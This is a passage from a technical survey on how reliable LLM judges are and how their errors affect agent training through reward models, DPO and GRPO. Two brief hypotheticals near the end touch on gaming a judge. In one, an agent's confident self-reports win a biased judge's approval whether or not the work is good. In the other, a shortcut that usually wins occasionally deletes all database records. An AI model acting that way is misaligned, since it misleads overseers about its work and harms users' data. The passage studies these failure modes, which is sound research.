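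Even when discrimination is stable, a single agreement figure does not show which way a judge errs. Ma and colleagues tested three other models as the agent judge. One of them, Qwen 3.5-397B, agreed with the human majority on 87 of the 100 trajectories, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet agreed on 86. Sonnet passed 2 of the 56 failed runs and rejected 12 of the 44 good ones, whereas Qwen passed 10 failed runs and rejected 3 good ones. An audit would therefore put the success rate at 34% with Sonnet as the judge and 51% with Qwen, compared with the 44% that people found. The team chose Sonnet because they preferred to understate an agent's success. As a source of rewards, Sonnet would reinforce few failed runs but would withhold the reward from more than a quarter of the good ones.

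### Who agrees with whom

Papers use "agreement" for comparisons between a judge and a person, between two people, between two judges, and between a judge and itself. Measuring how often a judge is right requires comparing its verdicts with reference labels, and the result is reliable only to the extent that those labels are correct.

*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised phone agents, reports that its judge agreed with people about task success in 97.0% of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.94. This is much better than the other results described here. But the two annotators labelled different halves of the runs, so we can't tell how often they would have agreed with each other, or whether the judge did better than a second person would have.

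A judge that does well on one kind of task may also not do well on another. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels record people's preferences. It came second to last on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

Agreement between people shows how clear the question is, and researchers often treat it as a practical ceiling for a judge. In the phone-agent benchmark with the parking task, Wang and colleagues had two to four people label each run, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. About 53% of those runs succeeded, so a judge that passed everything would agree with the final labels about 53% of the time. For the agent judge in *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled every run, and pairs of them agreed on an average of 89.3% of runs, with a kappa of 0.782.

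The judge's kappa of 0.709, which Ma and colleagues describe as close to this ceiling, measures agreement with the majority of three experts, whereas the ceiling comes from comparisons between single experts, whose labels contain more individual mistakes. The experts' average agreement of 89.3% means that they were split on about 16 runs, since two of the three pairs disagree whenever one expert differs from the others. On average, an expert therefore agreed with the majority on about 95% of the runs, compared with 86% for the judge. The experts' figure is somewhat inflated because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, but the judge was probably still further from human performance than the two kappas suggest.

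When people disagree with each other, a judge's low agreement with them may be due to the question rather than the judge. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used judges to grade agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. Judges and people agreed well on the quality of the final description (kappa 0.75), but less well on whether the agent's plan for testing its explanation was sound (kappa 0.48). People also agreed with each other less on the plans. The paper therefore uses the plan score only as a diagnostic.

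Agreement between two judges can reveal errors but can't rule them out. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) had two automated classifiers decide whether a model's written reasoning was faithful, and they agreed on 73.1% of 10,276 cases. When two classifiers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate was at least 13%. Judges that agree with each other much more often than they agree with people may share a bias. *EVIDENT* (2026) found no such gap for three judge models on 126 runs by agents that operate graphical interfaces.

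A second judge can also show which conclusions depend on the choice of judge. Ma and colleagues had Sonnet, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Qwen grade all the runs of ten agents. The judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order but gave them different success rates. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, received 48.8%, 53.5% and 58.5%. Qwen scored agents from its own model family 6.8 points higher than Gemini did, but other agents only 1.3 points higher.

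### A judge compared with itself

A developer can check a judge's consistency without any labels by running it again on the same inputs. Ma and colleagues ran their agent judge three times on fixed sets of runs from two agents, and the reported success rate varied by less than two percentage points. That is stable enough for reporting a success rate, but the judge may have passed different runs each time, since changes in opposite directions cancel out in the total.

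A judge can also repeat the same mistake every time. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for repeatability, Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent, with a reliability of 0.992 on a scale where 1 means identical verdicts. It also had the largest position bias. The researchers showed every pair of answers in both orders, so a judge without position bias would have chosen each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B's rate differed from that by 19 percentage points.

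Position consistency, the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the order changes, catches this kind of mistake. Qian (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, measured it on pairs of short Chinese essays written by a small language model. Two separate copies of the judge read each pair in opposite orders and chose the essay that sounded less like AI. They chose the same essay in 79.5% to 83.3% of pairs, and in 307 of 382 overall. Each copy read the pair only once, so some of the disagreements may have come from randomness rather than order. Agent runs are much longer than these essays, so position consistency for agent judges could be quite different.

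Position consistency, the share of pairs for which a judge picks the same run in either order, limits how accurate the judge can be. If one run in each pair is really better, a judge that changes its pick when the order is swapped is wrong in one of the two orders. A judge with 80% position consistency can therefore be right in at most 90% of single readings, averaged over both orders. High consistency does not guarantee accuracy, however. A judge that always prefers the longer run would be perfectly consistent but could be wrong about most pairs.

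How often a judge changes its verdict when the two answers are swapped also depends on how hard the pairs are. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges and found that the median judge changed its verdict in 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7% on MT-Bench to 38.0% on JudgeBench, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more consistent on JudgeBench.

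### Errors from small samples

Many of these tests use few items, so the measured rate can differ a lot from the true one. Qian trained a model on the judge's choices, then compared its essays with the starting model's. In 20 pairs, the judge gave the same verdict whichever essay came first, and it preferred the trained model's essay in 18 of them. That is a rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 69.9% to 97.2%. An agreement rate based on 18 matches with human labels in 20 runs has the same interval.

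Qian used the Wilson method, which finds the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For an observed rate p in n items,

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%.

The simpler formula, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 77% to 103%, which includes impossible values. Both formulas assume the items are independent. Qian's pairs came from only eight prompts, and essays on the same prompt may resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

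A test with many runs may still contain few of the cases needed to estimate a particular rate. The user judge's false-positive rate of 60% rests on ten failed users, and its Wilson interval runs from 31% to 83%. This overlaps with the interval for its true-positive rate, 72% to 88%, so the 100 trajectories cannot rule out that the judge passes failed users as often as successful ones. Ma and colleagues would need more failed users to settle this, and labelling another hundred ordinary conversations would add only about ten. Detecting a change in a judge is harder because both the earlier and later measurements have sampling error.

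### Errors from tuning

A Wilson interval does not account for the error introduced when a developer adjusts a judge until it does well on a particular set of labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that scores code quality from 1 to 5. An automated process rewrote the judge's prompt to match reference scores on a small subset of the 54 repositories. With that prompt, the judge reached 80% exact agreement on the subset but only 51.9% on the full set.

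The paper gives the size of the subset as 15 in two places and as 10 in another. With 15 repositories, 80% is 12 matches, and the Wilson interval runs from 55% to 93%. The 51.9% lies outside this interval, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. With 10 repositories, 80% is 8 matches, and the interval runs from 49% to 94%, which includes 51.9%, so chance could explain the whole drop.

The 51.9% may overstate agreement on new code. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 repositories, and these are probably the ones used for tuning. If so, the judge matched 12 of those 15 but only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

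But the labels for those 39 repositories also differ, because they came from another language model, which Wahi's team had tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. Errors in that model's scores may be why the judge matched them less often. To separate the effect of tuning the judge from the effect of the labels, engineers would have to score some repositories that were not used in that tuning.

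## How pairwise verdicts become a policy update

A pairwise verdict records which of two runs the judge preferred, but not by how much. To train an agent on these verdicts, the developer can fit a reward model to them, use DPO to train the policy directly on the preferred and rejected runs, or reward each run for how often it beats other attempts at the same task. A wrong verdict affects training differently in each case.

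### Fitting a reward model

To fit a reward model, the developer adjusts its scores until the Bradley–Terry formula gives a high probability to the verdicts that the judge actually returned. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log P(the preferred run wins).

If the network scores run A at 1 and run B at 0, it gives A a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the judge preferred A and 1.31 if it preferred B. In the second case, the update is larger and moves the scores towards the opposite order.

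In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people compare one- or two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots. A reward network assigned a reward to every step of a clip, and the formula for predicting which clip people would prefer used the sum, so a verdict on a whole clip still produced a reward for each action. A tie counted as half a win for each clip. *Beyond Human Preferences* (2024) uses much the same method but has a language model choose between the trajectories.

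Under the formula, a clip that scores 10 points lower than another has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being preferred, so a single careless answer about such a pair can distort the scores. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the probability of any answer at 5% or more. A developer can make the same assumption about an LLM judge.

A single score per run also can't represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a network that scores runs separately can't compare their details. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, instead learns to choose between two videos shown together. On unfamiliar data, this training produced a rank correlation of 0.655 with the correct order (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.325 for training with the Bradley–Terry formula.

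### Training on preferred and rejected runs

Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the usual aim of reinforcement learning with a penalty, which is to earn a high reward r while staying close to the starting model. The best policy for this aim takes the starting model's probability for each output, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

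r = β log(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. The policy's probabilities can therefore replace the reward model's scores. The loss is again −log P(the preferred run wins), but training now changes the policy itself.

At the start of training, the policy is identical to the starting model, so both rewards are zero apart from the constant, and every pair has a weight of 0.5 in the update. Once the policy favours the run the judge preferred by 2 points, the pair's weight falls to 0.12. But if the judge labelled a pair wrongly, and the policy has learned from other pairs to favour the run that is actually better by 2 points, that pair's weight rises to 0.88. As the policy improves, wrong verdicts can therefore affect the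 update more than correct ones.

*FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer financial questions with software tools, built such pairs by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare each of the agent's runs with a reference run, with the two shown in random order. The team then discarded ties and pairs in which the judge preferred the agent's run. This removes the pairs in which the judge wrongly preferred the agent's run, but keeps those in which it wrongly preferred the reference.

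*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a pair consists of two whole runs, DPO gives every action in a run the same credit, as GRPO does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pairing single steps instead. In its example, two attempts reach the same page of a form, where one sets the priority field to "High", as the task requires, and the other sets it to "Low", so the pair compares only that choice. This method requires two attempts to reach the same page in the same state, which probably happens less often as runs get longer.

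### Using the win rate as an advantage

GRPO needs one number for each attempt in a group, and a judge can provide it by comparing the attempts with each other. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) trained image generators this way, using each attempt's win rate as its number. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a single-author draft, works out what the method optimises when a task has many steps and the judge makes mistakes. Most of Yu's experiments train small neural networks on classic control problems, and a program generates the verdicts from the true scores.

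Suppose K runs start from the same situation, and the judge compares every pair. Run i gets +1 for each run it beats, −1 for each run it loses to, and 0 for each tie. Its advantage is the average:

advantage of run i = (sum of its results against the other runs) / (K − 1).

With four runs ranked A, B, C, D from best to worst, A wins all three of its comparisons and gets an advantage of +1. B beats C and D but loses to A, so it gets (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +1/3. The next table also shows what happens if the judge gets one comparison wrong.

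| Run | All verdicts correct | B–C verdict flipped | A–D verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1/3 |
| B | +1/3 | −1/3 | +1/3 |
| C | −1/3 | +1/3 | −1/3 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1/3 |

In a group of four runs, flipping one verdict raises one run's advantage by 2/3, lowers another's by the same amount, and leaves the rest unchanged. In a group of eight, the change would be only 2/7, because each run's advantage averages seven verdicts instead of three. The advantages always add up to zero, since every win for one run is a loss for another.

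All the runs come from the current policy, so a run's advantage estimates how much more often it wins than loses against that policy's typical attempts. On average, the update therefore makes the policy more likely to beat a frozen copy of itself. Each update replaces the copy, so the policy always competes with its latest version. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) is similar but compares each new run with a stored set of recent ones, typically 10 to 100.

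Yu also applies the formula within runs. At several points, the judge compares what happened from that moment to the end of each run, leaving out runs that have already ended. An action then gets credit only for what followed it. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the average return (total reward per run) was 1,094 with separate credit for each step and −39 with the same credit for every step. On LunarLander, where a policy must land a spacecraft on a pad, the average returns were 262 and 151 respectively, although results with whole-run credit varied widely across the five training runs.

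A reward model trained on the same comparisons can also assign credit to individual steps. On LunarLander, with ten training runs per method, the reward model led to a return of 205, compared with 262 from using the win rates directly. The reward model may have done worse because it fit only about 70% of the comparisons there. Neither method was clearly better across the other tasks.

The main disadvantage of pairwise judging is the number of comparisons. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) reduces it for language-model agents by holding a tournament. In a group of eight runs, the judge first compares seven with the eighth, a reference run that the policy produces without random sampling. The results determine the pairings for a knockout tournament, and each run's final rank determines its advantage. This takes 14 comparisons, each in both orders, instead of the 28 needed to compare every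 pair. On travel-planning tasks, agents trained with the tournament won 32.5% of comparisons against reference answers, nearly the same as the 32.9% for agents trained with all 28. Yu makes comparisons only at every tenth step. This used about 10% of the verdicts and hardly changed the returns on LunarLander and HalfCheetah.

### Frequent wins and rare losses

A narrow win and a large win both count as +1, so the update favours the action that wins more often, even if its average result is worse. In Yu's example, one action always earns 0. The other earns +1 90% of the time and −20 the other 10%, for an average of −1.1. The second action wins 90% of its comparisons with the first and loses 10%, so its average verdict is +0.8 and training makes it more likely.

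An agent that updates a database might use a shortcut that makes nine runs out of ten slightly faster but deletes all the records in the tenth. If the judge prefers the faster run whenever the records survive, the shortcut wins nine comparisons out of ten. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because each verdict is already correct. The developer would need to measure how severe the rare failure is, or rule it out separately.

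Replacing verdicts with scores doesn't necessarily solve this either. Yu simulated a choice among five actions, one of which won often but occasionally lost a lot. In all 20 training runs, GRPO received the actual rewards and still failed to settle on the action with the best average. It failed because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, this keeps every advantage above −2.65, whether the attempt loses 20 points or 20,000. Without the division, all 20 runs settled on the action with the best average.

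Ignoring the size of a win also has benefits. In a version of this test with all rewards 1,000 times larger, the method without the division found the best action in only 14 of 20 training runs, while comparisons found it in all 20. *GOPO* (2026) discards the size of score differences on the grounds that reward models trained on preferences are often more reliable about which answer is better than about how much better it is.

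When outcomes don't depend on chance, the conflict between frequent wins and a high average largely disappears. Yu proves that the best policy is then stable, meaning that training corrects small departures from it. Training on comparisons can still leave a policy well short of the best known result. On HalfCheetah it reached a return of 1,481, while PPO, a standard algorithm that used the true rewards and a second network to predict them, reached 4,488. GRPO with the true rewards reached only 1,622, so most of this gap probably comes from other features of PPO rather than from losing information about the size of rewards.

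### Comparing runs instead of scoring them

Comparing every pair takes far more requests than scoring, so pairwise verdicts have to be better than scores to justify the extra requests. Yu tested this with two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. They read 2,046 short descriptions of LunarLander runs, each covering a run from some moment to its end and giving the craft's position, speed and tilt, its engine use and the outcome. In separate tests, the judges scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions in a group, or compared two at a time.

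Yu checked the resulting verdicts against the simulator's true reward, counting a tie as half right, so guessing would score 50%. The figures for scoring and ranking cover 6,792 pairs, and those for direct comparison cover 823 of those pairs.

| Judge | Scoring | Ranking | Comparing two | Scored pairs that tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

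Ranking was more accurate than scoring by 7.2 points for Flash-Lite and 10.5 for Flash. On the pairs that the judges compared directly, comparison was more accurate than scoring by 8.2 points for Flash-Lite and 9.9 for Flash. A ranking covers every pair in a group in one request, so it can be cheaper than scoring.

Ties explain much of the difference. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so about half the pairs got equal scores, whereas its rankings tied only 2.7% of pairs. When the scores differed, the better run got the higher one in roughly 61% of pairs for Flash and 63% for Flash-Lite. That is closer to the ranking results, though these pairs may be easier to judge.

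These percentages probably understate how good the judges were. When one craft had crashed and the other hadn't, the judges always ranked them correctly. They were right only 62% to 66% of the time when one craft had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those timeouts, the craft was already standing still on the ground, but its engines were firing slightly, so the simulator withheld the landing bonus. The judges' instructions did not mention this rule.

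A developer may be able to reduce ties without switching to comparisons. Liu and colleagues average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a run might get 7.3 instead of 7. Yu's test used ordinary whole-number scores, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage of comparisons would remain with weighted averages.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge adds nothing to the update when it gives every run in a group the same score. Nearly equal scores can be worse. If four runs get 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86, GRPO divides by the tiny standard deviation and gives the first an advantage of −1.41 and the last +1.41. In an example from training, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge's scores for the same run varied about as much as its scores for different runs. The update from such a group mostly follows random noise.

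Their own agents learned much more from comparisons than from scores. On the travel tasks, agents trained with the tournament won 41.8% of comparisons with the reference answers, while those trained with GRPO on scores won 16.4%, no more than before training. But the judge saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls when comparing runs and only the final answer when scoring them, so some of the improvement may come from the extra evidence. LLM judges also decided the final results by comparing pairs, which could favour agents trained on a similar test.

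Comparisons can also make a judge more sensitive to style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the chat answer in each pair that a judge had rejected, making it more confident, wordier or more flattering. The preference changed in about 35% of cases when the judges compared the answers, but in only 9% when they scored them separately. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families.

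The researchers also tested pairs in which both answers followed the formatting instructions equally well. The judges gave the two answers equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons. These results are compatible with Yu's. A coarse score hides small differences in both quality and style, while a direct comparison reveals them. Comparisons are therefore more useful if the judge responds to differences that matter for the task, and riskier if the agent can easily imitate what the judge rewards.

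### What wrong verdicts do to the update

The effect of a judge's mistakes depends on which pairs they affect. Suppose the judge flips every verdict with the same probability e. A run that should get +1 then gets +1 with probability 1 − e and −1 with probability e, so its average is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

A flip rate of 10% leaves 80% of the signal, a rate of 25% leaves half, and a rate of 50% leaves none. Below 50%, the update still points in the right direction on average, but the signal is weaker and individual verdicts vary at least as much as they would without flips.

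A wrong verdict does harm in proportion to the true difference between the two runs, so mistakes about nearly equal runs matter less. In an invented example, the four runs A, B, C and D have true scores of 9, 6, 5 and 0. Multiplying each run's advantage by its true score and adding the results shows how strongly the update favours better runs. With correct verdicts, the total is 9.33. It falls to 8.67 if the judge flips the verdict on B and C, which differ by one point, and to 3.33 if the judge instead flips the verdict on A and D, which differ by nine.

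*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a preprint on agents that talk with people who need care, found that most of its judge's errors were of the less harmful kind. The judge disagreed with the human majority on 75 pairs. In 51 of these, it picked a winner where people had called a tie. In the other 24, or 6% of all pairs, it picked the opposite winner. However, errors on close pairs matter more if most pairs are close. Yu found this when a real judge supplied the rewards and nearly every early run crashed.

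If the order of the two runs is random, position bias helps each run as often as it hurts, so it adds variance to the update but does not push the policy towards any particular action. It also weakens the useful signal, because pairs that the judge decides by position carry no information. If the judge does this in half of all pairs, and each pair gets a new random order, the effect is the same as flipping 25% of verdicts independently.

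Yu tested all these kinds of error on LunarLander by changing about 25% of the verdicts. The table gives the average final return over ten training runs.

| Errors in the verdicts | Win rates only | With a learned critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent flips | 70 | 259 |
| Errors near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Position bias | 250 | 263 |
| First run chosen when unsure | 249 | 263 |

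The basic method failed under independent flips, with a 95% confidence interval for the return of about −9 to 149. The other errors made little difference. The theory predicts this for errors near ties, but the result for position bias is harder to explain, since a new random order for each pair should have made the bias as harmful as independent flips. That result probably depends on how the experiment simulated the bias.

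The learned critic is a second network, trained on the same verdicts, that predicts from the two current situations alone which run will do better. Yu subtracts this prediction from the verdict. If one craft is hovering just above the pad and the other is tumbling, the critic might predict an average verdict of +0.9 for the first. A win then adds only 0.1 to the credit for its next action, because the situation already made the win likely. The prediction does not depend on the action, and the critic is trained only on earlier batches of runs, so subtracting the prediction leaves the average update unchanged but can make it less noisy.

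With the critic, training on LunarLander withstood every kind of error, but training on Acrobot was less robust. In Acrobot, the policy swings up a two-part pendulum, and its return fell from −86 to −101 with independent flips and to −142 with position bias. When the judge chose the first run whenever it was unsure, the return was −177, and two of the ten training runs failed badly. Yu had predicted that the critic would still help under position bias, but the tests did not confirm this.

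All of these results assume that the judge's errors don't depend on the policy's behaviour. In the theory, the chance of a flip depends only on how far apart the two runs are, and position bias depends only on the order. A real judge may also favour something the agent controls, such as a confident report of its own work. Suppose that when the more confident run is the worse one, the judge still prefers it 75% of the time. For these pairs, 1 − 2e is −0.5, so the average verdict favours the worse run. Collecting more verdicts or randomising the order would not help, because these errors don't cancel out. The update makes confident reports more common, whether or not the work is good.

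## Whether a more accurate judge trains a better agent

A developer has to choose a judge before training starts, usually by comparing its verdicts with human labels on other agents' runs. This helps only if a judge that does better on those runs also trains a better agent. Wang and colleagues tested this with MobileJudgeBench, their set of 931 labelled phone-agent runs that includes the parking task. They measured the accuracy of 30 judges, meaning how often each agreed with the human labels, and then trained agents using rewards from three LLM judges and a checking program.

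### Thirty judges on the same runs

Four agent models produced the runs by attempting 289 tasks in 68 Android apps. Wang and colleagues tested five judge methods from earlier work and the simple judge with a short prompt, running each on five language models: Qwen2.5-VL-72B, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.6V and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Method | What the judge sees | Accuracy, worst to best model |
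|---|---|---|
| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its element tree | 76.4–83.8% |
| A3, essential states | A generated list of subgoals, each checked against a few screenshots at a time | 78.1–83.7% |
| AndroidArena | Actions and screen elements as text | 79.0–88.2% |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps and scrolls marked | 80.1–90.6% |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, element list and a summary of the steps | 82.8–89.3% |
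| Simple judge | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 84.9–90.9% |

The simple judge was the most accurate method on three of the five models and came within 1.2 points of the best method on the other two. Across the whole grid, the method explained 49% of the variance in accuracy and the model 21%, but the two weak A3 methods accounted for most of the method's share. Without them, the method explained 11% and the model 49%. Wang and colleagues treat the second result with caution because they chose what to exclude after seeing the data.

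The screenshots mattered most among the simple judge's inputs. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini reached 91.2% accuracy with 16 fairly sharp screenshots and 86.6% with 192 very small ones. With only three screenshots, adding the agent's written reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points but did not raise Qwen's.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

To find mistakes that don't depend on the method, Wang and colleagues collected the runs that at least four of the five older methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 were good runs that the judges rejected. With Qwen, 71 of the 78 were failed runs that the judges accepted.

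GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to decide from the last screenshot, which the researchers call last-frame anchoring. In one run, the agent created the required subfolder, "Agent_created", in the phone's DCIM folder and then moved to another location. The judges failed the run because the last screen didn't show the new folder. Qwen most often overlooked a condition in the task, such as "nearest" in the parking example, or accepted a half-finished task, such as the unsaved note. It also accepted screens that merely looked right. In one task, the agent had to find the cheapest one-way flight from Hong Kong to London, and the judges passed a run in which it reached the list of flights but didn't identify the cheapest.

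GPT-5-mini's strictness depended heavily on which screenshots it was given. It accepted 62% of successful runs when given only the last screenshot, and 95.5% with the SPA-Bench method, which provides all of them. Qwen remained more lenient even with the SPA-Bench method, accepting about 40% of failed runs, compared with about 15% for GPT-5-mini with the same screenshots and instructions.

### Four rewards for the same agent

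Wang and colleagues trained four agents from UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a small open model that operates phones and computers. They used GRPO on the easier tasks of AndroidWorld, a benchmark that has a checking program for every task. One agent's reward came from these programs, and the other three were rewarded by the simple judge running on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 or Qwen. All other settings were the same. The checking programs then graded all four agents.

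| Source of reward | Accuracy against human labels | Success on easy tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all 116 tasks, best checkpoint | Success on all 116 tasks, final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking programs | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents trained with more accurate rewards did better, and small differences in accuracy went with large differences in success. However, the checking programs supplied both the reward and the final grade for the best agent, so Wang and colleagues regard its result as an upper bound. The evidence about LLM judges is therefore mainly that the agent trained with GPT-5-mini as judge did better than those trained with the other two. The accuracy figures come from the benchmark's 205 AndroidWorld runs, of which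 GPT-5-mini judged 189 correctly and the other two judges 182 each.

The success rates are averages over three random seeds, but the seeds seem to vary only the test tasks. The reported computing time for each reward source, about 100 GPU-hours, is enough for one training run. A second run with the same judge could have produced a noticeably different agent, and the experiment doesn't measure that variation.

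GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 mostly erred by rejecting successful runs and Qwen by accepting failed ones. GPT-5.2 had a precision of 93.7% and Qwen 80.2%. Since 78 of the 205 runs had succeeded, these figures imply that GPT-5.2 accepted 4 failed runs and rejected 19 successful ones, while Qwen accepted 18 failed runs and rejected 5 successful ones. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did 2.7 points better on the easy tasks, which fits the view that accepting failed runs does more harm in training than rejecting successful ones.

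This difference depends on comparing each agent at its best checkpoint. On the full set of tasks, the two agents differ by 1.5 points at their best checkpoints, or about 5 of 348 test attempts, and they tie at the final checkpoint. A developer who relies on an LLM judge because no checking program exists would also have no such program for finding the best checkpoint. Wang and colleagues call the case against false passes suggestive, and the tie at the final checkpoint leaves little evidence for it.

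Training with the better judge also gave better results in a coding experiment. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs. In two of their runs, the reward came from a language model's predictions of which unit tests each program would pass, instead of the real test results. The trained model's best score on new problems, measured by running the tests, was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge, 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with the real test results as the reward. Both judges had recall above 90%, but the smaller one had lower precision. Again there was only one training run per judge. Each judge's error rates were also measured on programs written by the model it was training, so they don't show how the two judges would compare on the same programs.

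### Ranking agents instead of training them

Wang and colleagues also tested which measures of judge quality predict how well a judge ranks agents. They treated each of the four agent models on each of the six source benchmarks as a separate agent, giving 24 to rank. For each of the 30 judges, they calculated the rank correlation between its ordering and the human one. F1 was the best predictor of this correlation, at 0.90, and balanced accuracy reached 0.87. Precision had no relation to it, at 0.00.

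A judge can achieve high precision by passing very few runs. The AndroidArena method on Claude had a precision of 91.1%, but it passed only 66.9% of good runs and ranked the agents worst, with a correlation of 0.69. The SPA-Bench method on Qwen had the lowest precision, 73.3%, yet its ranking correlation was 0.92, because its leniency raised the reported success rates of most agents without changing their order much. Those success rates were off by an average of 17 points, the largest error of any judge. Balanced accuracy was the best predictor of error in the success rates.

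These correlations probably overstate how well a judge's benchmark score predicts its ranking of agents elsewhere. The judges' accuracy and their rankings of the agents both come from the same 931 runs, and a judge that makes fewer mistakes on a set of runs will tend to report success rates closer to the human ones on that set. The agents' true success rates also ranged from 14% to 89%, and agents this far apart are easier to rank than close competitors.

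### How good a judge has to be

The training experiments compare fairly good judges. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how bad a judge can be before training stops working. They assume that every attempt at a task is either good or bad and that the judge gives a reward of 1 or 0. Good attempts then earn an average reward equal to the true-positive rate, and bad ones earn the false-positive rate. The difference between these averages is the judge's discrimination, J. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ, so

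average advantage of good attempts − average advantage of bad attempts = J / σ.

If p is the share of attempts that are bad and η is the learning rate, the simplest version of the model gives

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Every factor on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction of training. If J is positive, bad attempts become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, training has no systematic direction. If J is negative, bad attempts become more common until they replace the good ones. The last factor is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails, because a group then doesn't contain both good and bad attempts to compare. Training on a task therefore can't begin until the agent sometimes succeeds at it.

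According to this model, a judge with positive discrimination eventually trains as good an agent as a perfect judge does, but takes longer. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 25% of good attempts and wrongly accepts 25% of bad ones, so that J is 0.5. When half the agent's attempts are bad, learning is half as fast as with a perfect judge. When only 1% are bad, by the formula, it is about nine times slower. This is because a perfect judge would give nearly every attempt a reward of 1, so σ would be small and a rare failure would stand out, whereas the imperfect judge's false rejections keep σ large and hide the real failures.

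Rad and colleagues tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while randomly corrupting the test results. The table gives the share of new problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved on its first attempt, averaged over five training runs.

| Discrimination | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
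| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. After 1,410 updates, however, the models trained on imperfect rewards were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show that such rewards lead to the same final result. A developer with a limited budget would therefore get a better model from a better judge, even if the theory is right about unlimited training.

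The two rows with a discrimination of 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine learning speed. Rad and colleagues conclude that false passes are especially dangerous, but their formula implies that this depends on how often the agent succeeds. At a success rate of 12.8%, a judge that wrongly rejects 70% of good programs gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. A judge that wrongly accepts 70% of bad programs rewards most attempts, and learning is less than half as fast. Once the agent succeeds more than half the time, false rejections slow learning more than false passes do.

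The same formula may explain the tie between GPT-5.2 and Qwen. For an agent that succeeds in about 35% of its attempts, J / σ is 1.61 for both judges, even though Qwen had the higher discrimination on the AndroidWorld runs (about 79 points, compared with about 72 for GPT-5.2). This comparison is rough because the error rates come from runs by other agents.

All 30 judges in MobileJudgeBench had a discrimination of at least 54 points, so the theory predicts that any of them could improve an agent. The theory also assumes small updates, and its prediction of the same final result holds only without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, the agent stops changing when the effect of the reward balances the effect of the penalty. The reward has a weaker effect when the judge has lower discrimination, so the agent stops improving earlier, however long training continues.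 Wang and colleagues used such a penalty, which is another reason to expect their more accurate judges to produce better agents.

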